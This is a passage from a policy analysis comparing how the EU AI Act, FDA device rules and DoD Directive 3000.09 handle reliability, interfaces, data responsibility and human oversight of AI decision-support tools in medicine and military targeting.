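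The FDA expects makers of exempt software to provide clear, accessible documentation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). But the guidance is not binding. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) find it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment.

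If software counts as a device, its maker must have a quality system, analyse use errors, and report serious injuries and certain malfunctions. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker must also show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, rather than that it meets a fixed miss rate. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries involving devices. Their other duties over the data feed come mostly from contracts, accreditation and negligence law.

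### Weapons and the software that recommends targets

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the latest public text of Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in American weapons. It requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions they will perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also show the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

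The consoles on the *Vincennes* might have met those requirements, since operators can fail to read an altitude display even when it is easy to understand. A later part of the directive comes closer to requiring joint testing. Before the military fields certain autonomous weapons, senior officials must verify that the interface, training and doctrine have together been shown to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

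The directive requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, but it sets no failure rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. Some weapons also need senior review, in which three officials approve the weapon before development and three before fielding. Before these weapons are fielded, officials must also confirm that monitoring will detect changes in the environment, the data inputs and how units use the weapon. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected do not need the review, nor do some supervised defences against incoming attacks.

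The directive appears to cover software that just recommends targets only when the software is part of a weapon system. It excludes systems that "are not weapon systems", but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out possible targets to an operator or rank targets already selected. Software in a fighter jet that does this for the jet's own missiles is therefore covered. The directive appears not to cover a separate program that gives headquarters a ranked list of targets, which staff later use to assign aircraft.

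Rosen and Anderson-Samways read the directive the same way in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Lawmakers seem to agree, since a House bill would extend the directive to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about force. An analyst at the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. For now, a pilot's targeting display has to meet the directive's interface rules, while a program that ranks 1,000 targets for a headquarters probably does not. The law of war and the department's general AI principles apply to both.

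The directive is under revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no replacement appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the one to check a system against.

Some people fear that the new version will be weaker. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary on 12 June about the risk that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit the judgement of commanders and operators. Tsotniashvili, quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), points out that the executive can also reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without congressional approval.

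Congress is considering firmer rules. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes a Senate defence bill that covers AI used in targeting and requires training in how to question and override its output. Negotiators still had to reconcile the Senate bill with the House version, and the final bill usually reaches a vote in December or January.

One senator's proposed ban on autonomous killing included an unusually concrete reliability requirement. To get a waiver, the military would have had to show that the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. An early version of Maven would have failed this test, since it correctly identified 60% of tanks, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snow its score fell to 30%, so the result also depends on who picks the test conditions. The Senate bill kept the ban but dropped the waiver.

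At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports their concern that the software can produce output faster than people can confirm it. This appears to be the hearing listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), with witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. The commission cannot pass laws, and the warning does not by itself establish how long a proper check takes.

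### The three regimes side by side

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | FDA, software that counts as a device | Directive 3000.09, weapon systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability to show | An appropriate level, which the maker declares | Safety and effectiveness, often by comparison with a device on sale | Sufficient confidence after realistic tests |
| Interface | Operators can interpret, override and stop the system | Users can perform critical tasks safely | Trained operators can understand it, see its status and switch functions off |
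| Data and connections | The maker specifies the inputs; the user organisation answers for data it controls | Mainly the maker, for the device and its intended connections | The military service that owns the system |
| Who checks | An outside body for many medical devices; often the maker for other uses | The FDA, before sale for most devices above the lowest risk | Senior officials for certain autonomous weapons; military testers for the rest |

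All three leave the failure rate to someone's judgement, which is defensible because a rate suitable for a sepsis warning would be unacceptable for a missile. The larger gap is that the table omits exempt medical software and stand-alone targeting programs. Both are decision-support systems, and they face the fewest checks because a person is supposed to review their output.

European aviation relies less on that assumption. The AI Act leaves aircraft mostly to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account in its own rules. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal for such rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. It covers AI that assists a person and AI that works with one as a team. Under EASA's approach, an applicant defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the training and test data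 represent them, and assesses how people will work with it.

Aviation also assigns responsibility for data more clearly. Under Regulation 2017/373, a company that supplies aircraft navigation databases can obtain a certificate for that work, so airlines have a recognised supplier to hold to account. The industry updates this data on a 28-day cycle. Armies cannot simply copy this arrangement, because an enemy hides changes such as a moved headquarters, while airports announce runway closures. But armies could still certify whoever maintains the records of schools and hospitals, since the locations of these buildings are seldom concealed.

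### When everyone thinks someone else checks the data

Suppose the change of lactate units from the earlier example happens at an outside laboratory. Three parties could have prevented this, and each has a reason to think that another would:

| Party | What it assumes | Why that seems reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | The hospital sends lactate in the right unit | The instructions name the unit |
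| The hospital | The software rejects data it cannot use | The contract says that the supplier "maintains the connection" |
| The nurse | Someone has checked the numbers behind the score | The screen shows no unit and no error |

The AI Act does not settle in advance who is responsible, so lawyers could argue about it for years after a patient's death. The maker specified the input, as Article 13 requires, but may not have made the software as resilient as Article 15 requires. The hospital can argue that the laboratory controlled the unit. The nurse had a duty to watch for anomalies but had no way to see this one.

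A contract can assign the work beforehand in four sentences:

- The laboratory gives the hospital 14 days' notice of any change to a unit or code.
- The hospital's integration manager, or a named deputy, tests the change on a copy of the system and approves it in writing.
- The supplier's software rejects any result without an agreed unit and alerts the manager within five minutes.
- Until the manager clears the fault, the screen shows "not assessed" and nurses check the affected patients by hand.

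The hospital needs to include the first sentence in its contract with the laboratory and the third in its contract with the supplier. The other two belong in job descriptions and ward procedures. Nurses may then assume that a score on the screen was calculated from values in the right unit, but not that every value is correct.

Making one person responsible can work better than telling everyone to be careful. If the manager catches 90% of such faults, 10% get through. If three parties loosely share the duty and each catches 30%, about 34% get through (0.7³), even if they miss faults independently. But the AI Act requires two people to verify each match from certain systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. This helps only if the second person actually rechecks the match, and the pairs Skitka studied did no better than people working alone.

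In the military, the equivalent is an assigned duty. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a specific person in the chain of command to be accountable for each attack that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations. For the data, the order could require a named officer to sign a statement that an analyst has compared each fixed target with an image less than 30 days old. The officer also needs enough analysts to make those comparisons. An officer with five analysts and 1,000 targets to check overnight can do little to prevent the mistakes they are accountable for.

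The duty also has to specify what counts as a check. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years. The outdated record behind the strike on the school in Minab would apparently have qualified as one. Requiring recent evidence would have been more useful there than requiring non-AI evidence.

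CSET, the Georgetown research centre, recommends qualifying examinations for operators involved in lethal operations, regular certification of their units, and a responsible AI officer in each unit who documents incidents. The officer would also be responsible for noticing when a data check has lapsed.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Makers cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to people the software injures, including patients, though companies can still agree which of them reimburses the other.

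### Do human-oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require some form of human oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. Worse, the promise of oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, because officials can adopt it without fixing it and blame the operator when it fails. Green's cases concern government, but his argument also applies to hospitals.

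Suppose a hospital would normally refuse a model that is wrong in 5% of cases, but buys it because a rule requires nurses to review every output and the hospital expects them to catch 90% of the errors. They catch only half, so errors go uncorrected in 2.5% of cases. If the hospital would otherwise have waited for a model that errs in 1% of cases, the rule has made its patients less safe.

If the hospital would have bought the first model anyway and let it act alone, the same rule has halved the errors. Much of the dispute therefore depends on what organisations would do without the rule, which experiments on automation bias cannot show. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that there is no evidence that such oversight works. That goes too far if it means that people cannot catch errors, since the West Point cadets switched to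 the AI's wrong answer in only about 8% of trials. But catching some errors does not prove that human review is worth having.

There are reasons to keep the rules even if most errors go uncaught. The rules give operators the authority to refuse. Without it, a nurse who sees that a patient looks grey would have to defer to a score of 3%. They also oblige makers to build a way to stop the system. In war, the law requires a judgement that software does not make. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that recognising the shape of a tank does not settle whether attacking it at that moment is lawful, and asked whether the law of war might therefore limit the speed of such decisions (Woodcock, 2023, *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*).

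Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and to submit both to public review before adoption. He does not propose simply removing the person. The demand for evidence amounts to joint testing, and a supplier could not count the nurse as a safeguard without it. Secrecy would make public review of targeting software difficult, though an independent office with access to classified tests could do part of the review.

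Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, and a regulator could ask for test results showing that they can. The Senate's defence bill would require commanders and operators to be able to supervise, intervene in or end the use of force, but Just Security finds that the proposals don't specify how much time and information they need. The rules could set a minimum review time per target, based on tests that include wrong recommendations, and inspectors could then check whether operators get that time.
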